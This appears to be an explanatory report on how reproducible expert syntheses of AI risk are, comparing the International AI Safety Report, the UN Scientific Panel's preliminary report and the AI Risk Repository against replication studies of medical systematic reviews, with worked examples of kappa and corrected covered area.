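# How Reproducible Are the Expert Syntheses Used to Set AI Risk Priorities?

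## What an expert synthesis is and how its reproducibility is measured

An expert synthesis is a document in which experts gather the existing evidence on a question and state what it shows. Governments rely on such documents to decide which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) to address first. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027.

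It matters in practice whether a different group of experts would have given governments the same priorities as these documents, and there is some reason to doubt it. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. A few months later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported how 272 experts had rated 24 AI risks. Those experts gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations in place, and one of the five was environmental harm, which the 2026 safety report had dropped.

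Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope on purpose, partly to leave the broader harms to the UN Panel, so the two groups were answering different questions. A fair test of reproducibility has to hold the question fixed. A synthesis is reproducible if an independent team, given the same question and the same cut-off date for evidence, would reach the same conclusion. The cut-off date matters more for AI than for most subjects. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a figure of over a billion for conversational AI. Most of that gap probably comes from the passage of time and a slightly different definition, so it shouldn't be counted as a disagreement between experts.

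### The kinds of synthesis in use

A systematic review is a synthesis that searches for, selects and appraises studies by rules stated in advance. The method comes mostly from medicine. In *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 8*, Lewin, Oxman and colleagues (2009) explain to health officials that the explicit rules are meant to reduce bias and chance errors and let outsiders criticise the result. They also warn that the label is little guarantee of rigour, because teams differ in how strictly they follow the method. Some systematic reviews cover particular AI harms, such as one the UN Panel cites on racial disparities that AI produces in healthcare.

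A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. This requires studies that measured the same effect in comparable ways, and AI risk research has produced few sets of such studies so far. None of the main documents that rank or list AI risks is a meta-analysis.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report are narrative assessments, in which experts read, argue and write without fixed rules about which studies to include. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, with guidance from over 100 experts. It covers capabilities, risks and risk management for general-purpose AI. The UN Panel's report covers opportunities as well as risks, across seven domains from economics to child safety.

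A risk catalogue lists and sorts risks without ranking them. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into 24 subdomains. They found the frameworks by systematic review, so a single synthesis can be both a catalogue and a systematic review.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' probabilities or ratings, so the evidence consists of the experts' own judgements. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method over three rounds. In this method, experts rate each item anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

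These documents are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent documents would be. The 24 risks in the Delphi study are the 24 subdomains of the catalogue, and all five members of the study's core team also worked on the catalogue. Bengio chairs one international report and co-chairs the panel behind the other report, which cites the first.

### Recomputing, repeating, answering afresh, and being right

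People use the word "reproducible" for several different achievements, and a synthesis can manage one while failing another.

The easiest check is recomputing a result from the same data. Saeri and colleagues posted their data, so anyone can average the ratings and confirm that "dangerous capabilities" scores 3.49 out of 5 for severity. A mismatch would suggest an error in the code or arithmetic, but this check can't show whether another 272 experts would have given similar ratings.

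Repeating a review's stated method is harder. Slattery and colleagues reported their search terms, databases and search date (4 April 2024). A second team could run the same search and apply the same rules, but its success would depend on how complete the description was. In medicine, teams that try this often retrieve different numbers of records. This test can barely be applied to the narrative assessments. Bengio and colleagues describe drafting and rounds of outside review, but no search strategy or selection rule. The UN Panel states that it "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content", which leaves a second team no procedure to repeat.

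When a second team answers the same question afresh, it receives only the question and the cut-off date, and picks its own databases, selection rules and categories. This test is the most expensive and the closest to a government's concern, because a government that commissions a report also provides a question and lets the experts choose the rest. Only this test applies to every kind of synthesis, so the definition of "reproducible" above is based on it.

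A reproducible synthesis can still be wrong. Suppose ten laboratories test whether a chatbot helps novices with a dangerous procedure. Six find that it does and publish their results, while four find no effect and never write it up. Two review teams independently find the six published studies and conclude that the chatbot helps a good deal. They agree perfectly, but both overstate the effect because they are missing the same four studies. A second review of the same literature does not correct this problem, called publication bias, which Lewin and colleagues list among the reasons to limit confidence in a review.

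Expert panels' estimates can also be reproducible but inaccurate. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A new panel with the same training and reading might well reproduce the 21.5% chance of catastrophe that the first panel assigned to dangerous capabilities, but that estimate could still be badly wrong.

Reproducibility matters because if two competent teams reach incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. A reader who has seen only one team's report cannot tell whether that report is wrong.

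### The stages of a synthesis

A synthesis has seven stages: question, search, selection, extraction, analysis, judgement and wording. Each stage involves some analyst discretion, meaning defensible choices that the question and the stated method do not settle. The AI Risk Repository is a good example of these stages because Slattery and colleagues documented their choices unusually well.

The team was studying broad classifications of AI risk, so it left out documents about a single sector or location. The search returned 17,288 distinct records. The team screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from the screeners' decisions and showed them the papers most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when further relevant papers seemed unlikely.

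At the selection stage, inclusion criteria determine which studies, sources or risks count. Slattery and colleagues registered their protocol in advance but later added two exclusion rules, one of which excluded documents that cover only one category of risk. Of the 74 documents they included, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations, and 40 from recommendations by experts and others. More than half therefore came from a process that a second team, with different contacts, could not reproduce exactly. A newer search might have found many of the recommended documents, though, because 31 of the 40 recommendations came in after the original search.

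Five people shared the extraction, which means copying the relevant content out of each document. Each handled documents alone, and they met to settle conflicts. For the analysis, the team took an existing classification of risks from language models, chosen partly because it is widely cited, and altered it until the extracted risks fitted. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences how the risks are seen. A team that started from a different classification might have ended with 15 categories or 40, and the Delphi experts would then have rated a different list.

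Judgement is the step of deciding, from what the studies found, how serious or likely a risk is. The catalogue ends before this step, but the Delphi study includes it. Wording is the last step, and it matters most when many people must sign the text. The UN Panel describes its text as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point.

Medicine has checklists for much of this. Lewin and colleagues reproduce one called AMSTAR, whose eleven items include whether at least two people independently selected studies and extracted data. The AI Risk Repository would meet that item only in part, because two people screened titles and abstracts but one person at a time extracted the data. Lewin and colleagues point out that such tools can assess only what authors report. The tools also have fewer items on the later stages of a synthesis. Only one AMSTAR item, on whether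 the conclusions take the quality of the studies into account, deals directly with judgement and wording, which make up most of the work in a narrative assessment.

### Measuring agreement between two raters

Two people who screen the same papers will agree on some of them by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

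Suppose two screeners each go through 100 papers, with these results:

| | B includes | B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| **A includes** | 20 | 10 |
| **A excludes** | 10 | 60 |

The two screeners agree on 80 of the 100 papers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each includes 30% of the papers and excludes 70%. If they had decided at random at those rates, both would have included a given paper with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both would have excluded it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the screeners achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate.

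Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every record should be excluded. Before screening began, two members of Slattery's team independently judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). That percentage is compatible with very different kappas. If both had included ten records, both had excluded eleven, and each had included one that the other excluded, kappa would be 0.83. If both had excluded 21 and split the other two the same way, kappa would be slightly below zero, because two people who reject almost everything will nearly always agree by chance. The second case is probably closer to what happened. Only 91 of the 7,945 screened records (about one in 87) went on to a full reading, so a random 23 may well have contained no relevant papers. The exercise was fine for its purpose of aligning the two screeners, but it provides almost no information about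 how reliably they screened.

### Measuring overlap between reviews

Kappa needs a common pool of papers on which both raters decided. Finished reviews seldom come with one, but they do come with lists of included studies. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, devised a measure for comparing such lists, the corrected covered area:

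corrected covered area = (N − r) / (rc − r)

The calculation uses a table with one row for each distinct study, one column for each review, and a tick wherever a review includes a study. N is the number of ticks, r the number of rows and c the number of columns. Every study in the table has at least one tick, and the first doesn't indicate overlap, so the formula subtracts one tick per row from the numerator and one cell per row from the denominator. The result is the number of repeat inclusions divided by the number possible.

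Three reviews of 10 studies each, with 20 distinct studies among them, give N = 30, r = 20 and c = 3, so the result is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 10/40 = 0.25. It would be 1 if all three reviews had used the same 10 studies, and 0 if no study appeared in more than one. Without the correction, two reviews of five studies each would score 10/20, or 0.5, even if they had no studies in common.

Pieper and colleagues call overlap above 15% very high, and they found a median of 4% across 60 published overviews (reviews of reviews) in health. These labels are conventions. The overlap of 0.25, or 25%, in the example counts as very high, even though at least half of the 20 studies appear in only one review.

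With just two reviews, the formula reduces to the number of shared studies divided by the number of distinct ones. For the two screeners above, who agreed on including 20 papers and disagreed on another 20, the overlap is 20/40 = 0.50, close to their kappa. Adding 900 plainly irrelevant papers that both would exclude raises kappa to 0.66 but leaves the overlap at 0.50. Someone who wants to know whether two teams would build the same evidence base should therefore look at the overlap as well as kappa.

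Whether a high overlap score is good depends on the purpose. If two teams answered the same question from scratch, high overlap is reassuring because it means they found and accepted much the same studies. But if a government is counting how many reports support a claim, high overlap means it may be counting the same evidence several times.

The measure is also misleading when reviews differ greatly in size. Pieper and colleagues describe three reviews that include the same five studies, which gives a corrected covered area of 100%. Adding a fourth review with 50 other studies lowers the figure to 6.1%, although the first three still overlap completely. The AI documents are similarly uneven in size. The UN Panel's reference list has more than 380 entries, so even if it included all 74 documents in the AI Risk Repository, the corrected covered area for the pair would be only about 20%.

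## What happens when independent teams repeat a review

Most of the direct evidence on whether reviews are reproducible comes from medicine. Some researchers have repeated a published review's stated methods, and others have compared teams that answered the same question from scratch.

### Ten health reviews, repeated stage by stage

The most detailed test so far is the final study of the REPRISE project, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026). Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues repeated large parts of ten systematic reviews of treatments such as methadone for pregnant women with opiate addiction and light therapy for diabetic ulcers.

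The ten reviews came from a set of 300 published in November 2020. A review qualified only if its authors had reported every database search in full, stated how many records each search returned, listed the included studies and given each study's results. Its first meta-analysis also had to include at most ten studies. These reviews were therefore unusually well documented, and a typical review would probably be harder to repeat.

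Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, re-ran the searches. Two other researchers took the articles that the original reviewers had read in full, decided which qualified for the meta-analysis, extracted the numbers and pooled them. During this blinded phase they knew the question, the eligibility rules and the statistical method, but not the original decisions or results. The coordinator then revealed these, and in the unblinded phase the team traced each discrepancy to its cause, sometimes by writing to the original reviewers, and corrected the replicators' mistakes.

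The searches were the hardest part to reproduce. The specialists could run 45 of the 46, and the original authors had reported record counts for 43 of them. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of those 43 searches, and the other's did in 21. The two specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches, although both worked from the same printed search terms. The likely causes were syntax errors, limits that the original authors had applied but not reported, and differences between the platforms that host the databases.

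Screening went better, with the replicators disagreeing with the original reviewers on 13 of 185 articles (average kappa 0.82). Agreement varied widely between reviews, though. It was perfect for four reviews, but kappa was only 0.31 for a review of surgery for oesophageal cancer, because the replicators accepted 11 of the 12 articles and the original team had accepted 8. Four of the 13 disagreements came from vague eligibility rules in the published reviews, and another four came from the coordinator passing on the rules incorrectly or incompletely. Three were replicator errors, and two had no clear cause.

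At the extraction stage, 19 of 46 study results differed for reasons other than software. Some differences came from reading values off graphs, and three were plain errors by the original reviewers, such as counting participants twice. Others arose because the review didn't say which result to use. For example, a depression trial might report scores on two scales at three time points, and a second team without a rule for choosing among those six numbers has to guess.

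Hamilton and colleagues called a meta-analysis "fully replicable" if the pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) both came within 10% of the original. Eight of the ten failed this test in the blinded phase, and five still failed after unblinding. The test is strict, especially for small effects, and a repeat can fail it over a difference that would lead few doctors to change a prescription. The team measured differences between ratios on a logarithmic scale, so a repeat that gave a risk ratio of 1.12 instead of the original 1.10 would differ by (ln 1.12 − ln 1.10) / ln 1.10, or about 19%, and would fail.

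They therefore also counted "meaningful" differences, where the pooled estimate changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. They found one in the blinded phase and none after unblinding. It arose because the coordinator had not told the replicators about a limit on the length of follow-up, so they made a wrong decision about one study.

This is fairly reassuring, but the zero comes from only ten meta-analyses, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 28%. The unblinded replicators had also learned about decisions that the original reviewers never wrote down, which an independent team would not know. The new searches did not affect the pooled results, because the replicators worked from articles that the original reviewers had already found. The study therefore did not test whether a different search would have led to a different conclusion.

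The finding of no meaningful differences also depended on two choices about imperfect data. In one meta-analysis, the replicators had estimated some results from survival curves, using a method that its developers warn is inaccurate when the curves come with too little supporting information. In another, they had left out an eligible study because it reported medians and ranges instead of means. Hamilton and colleagues tried the opposite choice in each case. One pooled estimate lost statistical significance and the other reversed direction, which raised the share of meaningful differences from 0 to 20%. They decided on these checks after seeing the data, so the 20% is not a firm estimate either. But both alternatives were defensible, and another team could easily have started with them.

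After the replicators corrected their own errors, the remaining differences came mainly from unclear eligibility rules, missing instructions about which results to extract, and extraction errors by the original reviewers. Better reporting could fix the first two.

### Replications with worse results

An earlier test had considerably worse results. Ford, Guyatt and colleagues (2010) checked eight reviews with 16 pooled effects in total in *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions for irritable bowel syndrome*. They applied each review's own eligibility rules, looked for trials the reviewers had missed, extracted the data again and recalculated the effects.

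In five of the eight reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials were ineligible under the reviewers' own rules. Between them, six reviews missed 17 different eligible trials. Every review contained data extraction errors, which affected 15 of the 16 pooled effects. Five effects changed by 10% or more, and another four gained or lost statistical significance.

Ford and colleagues found four reversals in 16 (25%), while REPRISE found none in ten after unblinding. The samples are too small to show that the two rates differ, since 25% lies inside the REPRISE interval. We would also expect a higher rate from Ford and colleagues because they counted trials that the original reviewers had missed and did not restrict themselves to well-documented reviews. All their reviews also concerned one condition, so a few badly reported trials could have affected several reviews at once.

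Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, give a better idea of how ordinary reviews perform at the search stage. They randomly sampled 100 reviews from a single month, containing 453 database searches. More than a third of the searches lacked the detail needed to attempt a repeat. Another 142 required expert guesswork, most often about which platform the reviewers had used. The team could fairly compare record counts for 88 searches. Of these, 47 came within 10% of the original count and 41 did not, including six that were off by more than 1,000%. Only one review in the sample had searches that were all fully reported and reproducible.

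Although Rethlefsen was one of their two search specialists, Hamilton and colleagues swap the two figures when they cite this result, giving 41 as the number of searches that matched. The mistake barely affects their argument, but it resembles the slips they were counting in other people's reviews.

A different record count doesn't necessarily change a review's conclusion. One team might retrieve 5,000 records and another 4,000, and both might include the same eight trials. Rethlefsen and colleagues did not check whether the searches found the same records or whether the included studies would have changed. Their figures show that most review teams don't describe their searches well enough for others to repeat them, but not that the reviews' conclusions are unreliable.

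### Two teams with the same patient data

Surgeons use a bone-growth protein called rhBMP-2 to help vertebrae fuse after spinal surgery. After a controversy about its harms, including a possible cancer risk, the manufacturer, Medtronic, agreed in 2011 to hand its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access project. The project commissioned reviews from two respected centres, at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University. Both received the same research aims and the same records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. Each wrote its own protocol, and neither saw the other's methods or findings until both published in June 2013.

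Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) later compared the two reviews in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews*. The table gives some of the pooled results as risk ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all operations | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24), surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41), surgery from the back |
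| Cancer at 24 months | not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer at 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

The York team combined all types of operation and found that the protein significantly improved fusion. The Oregon team analysed each type separately and found no significant improvement in either of the two types with enough data. Yet Oregon's estimate for surgery from the back, 1.16, is slightly higher than York's overall estimate. It was not statistically significant because it was based on 637 patients rather than York's 1,078, which made the confidence interval wider.

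Both choices were reasonable. York had checked whether the protein worked differently in different operations and found no evidence that it did, which supports pooling them. Separate analyses protect against averaging over real differences but give less precise estimates. York also obtained patient data from the investigators of one additional trial, while Oregon identified the same trial but did not ask for its data.

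The two reviews' 48-month cancer results were close, and neither was statistically significant. Only Oregon reported the 24-month figure, which was high and statistically significant. Oregon warned that this figure needed cautious interpretation because the cancers were of different kinds.

The York team concluded that rhBMP-2 improves fusion but reduces pain too little to matter clinically, and that doctors should explain the trade-offs so that patients can choose. The Oregon team found "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft" and thought it difficult to say which patients should receive rhBMP-2 at all. Low and colleagues describe this as broad agreement with some differences of debatable importance. That is a fair description of the estimates, but a health service deciding whether to pay for rhBMP-2 could reasonably read the two conclusions as different advice.

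Both teams had almost the same data, so searching and copying errors explain very little of this gap. It came mainly from differences in analysis and judgement, which researchers study with far more teams in many-analyst experiments.

### Growth mindset: two meta-analyses in one journal

Two teams of psychologists produced a less tidy comparison by accident when they independently submitted meta-analyses of growth mindset programmes to *Psychological Bulletin* at around the same time. Many schools run these short programmes to encourage the belief that one's abilities can develop. Both papers appeared in 2023.

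Burnette, Billingsley and Banks (2023) looked at academic achievement, mental health and social functioning. They focused on two factors that might explain why results vary: whether the students belonged to a group expected to benefit, and how faithfully the school delivered the programme. When both were favourable, the average gain in achievement was 0.14 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they concluded that the programmes help some students, especially low-achieving and disadvantaged ones.

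Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) looked only at academic achievement and were much more sceptical. They tested 11 factors they had registered in advance and graded the studies against a list of best practices. They reported that 94% of the interventions had confounds, meaning that something other than the mindset lesson could have produced the result. Positive results were 2.5 times as likely when the authors were known to have money at stake, and the better studies were less likely to show a benefit.

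The two teams asked somewhat different questions, so this is a weaker test of reproducibility than the rhBMP-2 case. Burnette and colleagues mainly wanted to know for whom the programmes work, while Macnamara and Burgoyne wanted to know whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim that they work. The same studies can support an answer of "some people" to the first question and "probably not" to the second.

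Burnette and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a future programme's effect should fall. For achievement it ran from −0.08 to 0.35, so a new programme might do slight harm, nothing, or a fair amount of good. In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, a commentary on both papers, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) objected to the habit of asking a yes-or-no question about effects that vary this much.

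In a version of the Hechinger article that KQED carried, the reporter came to think that the dispute was largely about whether one accepts the theory of growth mindset. If that is right, sharing data and agreeing on statistics would resolve the disagreement only partly.

### Vitamin D, and a procedure for choosing between reviews

*How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* (Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues, 2022) describes how Bolland and Grey found 24 systematic reviews on whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures. Many had conflicting results because the review teams had chosen different methods and included different trials. The question itself probably added to the confusion, since some trials gave vitamin D alone and others added calcium. Bolland and Grey reported that three meta-analyses all found that vitamin D alone does not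 prevent fractures at any dose.

A procedure for such cases has existed since 1997, when Jadad and two colleagues published a decision tree for tracing why reviews conflict and choosing the best one. It works roughly as follows:

1. If the reviews asked different questions, choose the one closest to the decision at hand.
2. If they asked the same question and included the same trials, choose the review of higher quality. If the quality is equal, compare how the reviewers extracted and combined the data.
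3. If they included different trials under the same selection criteria, compare how the reviewers searched and how they applied the criteria.
4. If the selection criteria also differed, compare publication status, the quality of the trials, language restrictions and whether the reviewers analysed individual patients' data.

Lunny and colleagues tested whether different people who follow this procedure choose the same review. They found 21 papers whose authors had used it, had one person delete the authors' answers, and then worked through each case themselves. They chose differently in 13 of the 21 cases (62%). This slightly overstates the disagreement, because in four of the 13 they chose the same review as the authors plus one more. In the other nine they chose something else entirely.

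The instructions are loose enough to explain much of this. In the last step, for example, Lunny and colleagues took "publication status" to mean whether a review included unpublished studies, while several other teams thought it meant how recent the review was. Twelve of the 21 author teams did not follow the steps in order at all. Lunny's team had to meet to agree on what each step meant before it could begin, and later recorded eight instructional videos. Two teams that both used Lunny's detailed rules would probably agree more often, but the study did not test that.

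The tree also has a flaw. It has assessors compare the quality of the reviews only when they include exactly the same trials, which did not happen in any of the 21 cases, so the assessors never reached the step about quality. For vitamin D, Lunny's team and the original authors chose the same review, which Lunny's team rated as having a high risk of bias.

The choice of review often made little difference. In 18 of the 21 cases, both chosen reviews pointed in the same direction. In the other three, one review showed a benefit and the other showed no clear effect. Two of those three compared injecting cement into a fractured vertebra from one side with injecting it from both, as did one other case among the 21. Across these three cement cases, Lunny's team twice chose a review that favoured the one-sided method and once chose a review that found no difference. The candidate reviews were not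 the same each time, so this may not be an inconsistency, but a doctor who followed the procedure carefully could have got either answer.

### Why AI risk syntheses may be harder to reproduce

Across these cases, teams that repeat a health review usually get different numbers but much less often reach a different conclusion. Hamilton and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to less fully reported reviews. They also note that little evidence exists on the replicability of anything other than simple meta-analyses. AI risk syntheses are less fully reported and are not simple meta-analyses, so they fall outside the range that has been tested.

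The REPRISE replicators had written rules, and gaps in those rules caused only a minority of the disagreements over screening and extraction. The International AI Safety Report has no published search strategy or selection rules, so someone trying to repeat it would have to do nearly the whole task without such guidance.

Trials with a numerical outcome also have the advantage that errors partly average out. Suppose eight equally weighted trials each show an effect of 0.2, and a reviewer misreads one of them as 0.4. The pooled estimate rises to 0.225, which is 12.5% too high and enough to fail the REPRISE test, but the conclusion stays the same. Evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, consists of test scores, incident reports, company disclosures and expert argument, which can't be averaged because they share no common unit. A whole paragraph of a narrative assessment may depend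 on a single study, and a team that misreads or misses that study may write a different paragraph.

It would also be harder to tell whether two syntheses of AI risk disagree. Researchers can compare meta-analyses by the direction and statistical significance of the pooled effect, which are crude measures that everyone can apply. There is no comparable convention for how far a risk must move in a ranking before the difference counts as meaningful.

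The boundaries of the subject are another problem. It is harder to decide whether a paper is "about" loss of control over AI than whether a trial compared methadone with buprenorphine. An example from software engineering gives some idea of the effect. In *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*, Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2022) repeated a review of how universities and software companies work together. The original team had included 33 publications and the second team included 43, but only 20 of the 56 distinct publications were in both sets, a corrected covered area of 36%.

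Part of the gap arose because Wohlin and colleagues deliberately searched in a different way. Another part came from the main inclusion rule, which required a study to have findings relevant to such collaboration. They accepted papers that discussed it in a single section, and learned only afterwards that the original team had wanted papers mainly about collaboration. Some of the remaining gap came from disagreement about individual papers, even though three people had scored each one.

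Reviews that share few studies can still reach similar conclusions. Woodman, Thomas and Dickson (2012), in *How explicable are differences between reviews that appear to address a similar research question?*, compared eight reviews of community programmes to promote physical activity. This field is closer to AI risk than drug trials are, because the programmes are complex and controlled experiments are scarce. Of the 28 studies in those reviews, 22 appeared in only one. The reviews still reached similar conclusions, but Woodman and colleagues observe that findings in such fields are often about how uncertain the data and methods are, and offer little substance for policy. Two AI risk reports could likewise agree that the evidence is limited without helping a government decide which risk to deal with first.

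## Which risks and which studies are let in

Before weighing any evidence, the experts writing a synthesis choose its scope, which determines which risks it can cover. They also choose which studies to accept as evidence about those risks. Scope probably matters more for a government's priorities, because risks outside it are not assessed at all.

### How the International AI Safety Report changed its scope

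The two full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* are useful to compare because they came out only 13 months apart, with the same chair and many of the same writers. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) has separate sections on 13 risks, while the second (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections on eight.

| Category | In both editions | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
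| Malicious use | harmful AI-generated content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | none | none |
| Malfunctions | reliability; loss of control | bias | none |
| Systemic risks | labour markets | global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | human autonomy |

Seven of the 14 distinct risks appear in both editions, which gives a corrected covered area of 50%. This figure slightly overstates the change, because the later edition still mentions some of the dropped topics in passing. It kept all four sections on malicious use but dropped five of the six on systemic risks.

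Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks" after consultation, partly to leave the broader harms to the UN Panel. They also think careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is most limited, and they cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which the countries at the 2023 summit emphasised risks at the frontier of AI. However, the declaration also recognised fairness and privacy as concerns.

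These are sensible reasons, but a second team asked to cover "emerging risks" could easily have drawn up a different list. The environment was dropped while labour markets stayed in, although training frontier models takes a great deal of energy. A year earlier, in a note on test results from o3, then a new OpenAI model, Bengio had listed energy use alongside labour markets and loss of control as areas the results could affect. Thin evidence doesn't explain what was included either, because the 2026 edition kept harms from AI-generated media, for which it describes the evidence as robust.

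The UK government's procedures for the first report, published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the final say on scope. In them, officials also asked that reports be comprehensive about the risks of whatever AI systems were in scope. The 2026 edition covers the same kind of AI as before but fewer of its risks, which departs from that principle. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the officials expected to revise the procedures before later reports.

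The timing also left governments with no current international report on discrimination, privacy and environmental harm for five months. The second edition came out in February 2026, the month the UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The Panel first met in March and covered those subjects in its July report.

### What the UN Panel leaves out

The General Assembly resolution that created the UN Panel restricts it to "the non-military domain", so the UN report does not address autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. The Panel takes this to rule out the misuse of chemical and biological technology too, where this concerns the military. It can discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to develop a pathogen, but probably not a state weapons programme that does the same.

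The first edition of the International AI Safety Report also excluded autonomous weapons, on the grounds that they use narrow AI (systems built for one task) and other forums deal with them. The second edition has no section on them. A government that relied on the two international series would therefore find no assessment of this risk. The AI Risk Repository includes it in the same subdomain as cyberattacks and other weapons.

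Some omissions from the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were deliberate. The Panel says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but doesn't explain how it decided which ones were pressing. It had little time for a formal procedure, because it produced the report within three months of its first meeting, through one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online ones. On the report's web page, the Panel promises thematic briefs and another annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, so the coverage may well grow.

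The two series also cover different technologies. The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, or systems that can perform many kinds of tasks. Bengio excluded biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations caused by narrow AI, but used evidence about narrow systems where it was relevant. The UN Panel also concentrates on general-purpose systems, but its scope includes narrow ones, and it cites studies of discrimination in lending and policing. Two teams asked about "discrimination by AI" could therefore start from quite different evidence if they defined "AI" differently.

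### Arguments over definition and framing

The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". Two weeks after the report came out, the writer Eryk Salvaggio objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems. Salvaggio compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union put "designed" back in its AI Act of 2024. The UN Panel then left out both that word and any mention of objectives.

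Salvaggio argues that policymakers who adopt such a definition will tend to overlook the companies responsible for harm. Salvaggio partly blames Bengio, whose warnings about existential risk concern systems that act in ways their designers did not anticipate.

Salvaggio compares the wordings fairly but explains the difference less convincingly. The OECD removed "human-defined" before the Panel existed, so Bengio's role on the Panel can't explain that change. Salvaggio also quotes the Panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. The Panel discusses at length how a few firms control AI development, and it is hard to name a risk that the definition kept out of the report.

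Wording of this kind can still affect how a synthesis assigns causes. Slattery and colleagues recorded whether each risk in their catalogue came from a human decision or from an AI system, based on how the original authors presented it. They attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Those shares partly reflect how authors phrase risks. One author might write that a chatbot leaks private data, and another that a company released a chatbot without protecting private data. Both sentences could describe the same event, but the first would count as a risk caused by AI and the second as one caused by humans.

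Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised a more basic objection to the 2025 International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). The paper draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules. On this view, nobody can establish that an AI model is safe by examining it alone. A hospital might install a very accurate diagnostic model and still harm patients if its staff stop checking the results.

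Dobbe complains that the 2025 edition deals mainly with technical ways of reducing risk. The chapter's title, "Technical approaches to risk management", makes that focus clear, and Dobbe acknowledges that the chapter mentions system safety. Dobbe's more damaging complaint is that the edition lists risks without discussing how complete the list is or how it was compiled. That criticism seems right, and it also applies to the 2026 edition, which explains why its scope was narrowed but not how its eight risks were chosen.

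In other respects the second edition moved closer to Dobbe's position. Its chapter on risk management covers institutional problems and societal resilience as well as technical safeguards. One of its core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had worked with Dobbe on a paper about hazard analysis for AI. A team of only system-safety engineers would probably have gone further and organised the risks by how accidents happen, giving governments a different list to rank.

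### How much of the field each framework covers

The AI Risk Repository suggests that experts differ widely about which risks to include. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks in it covered an average of 8 of its 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three quarters mentioned the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

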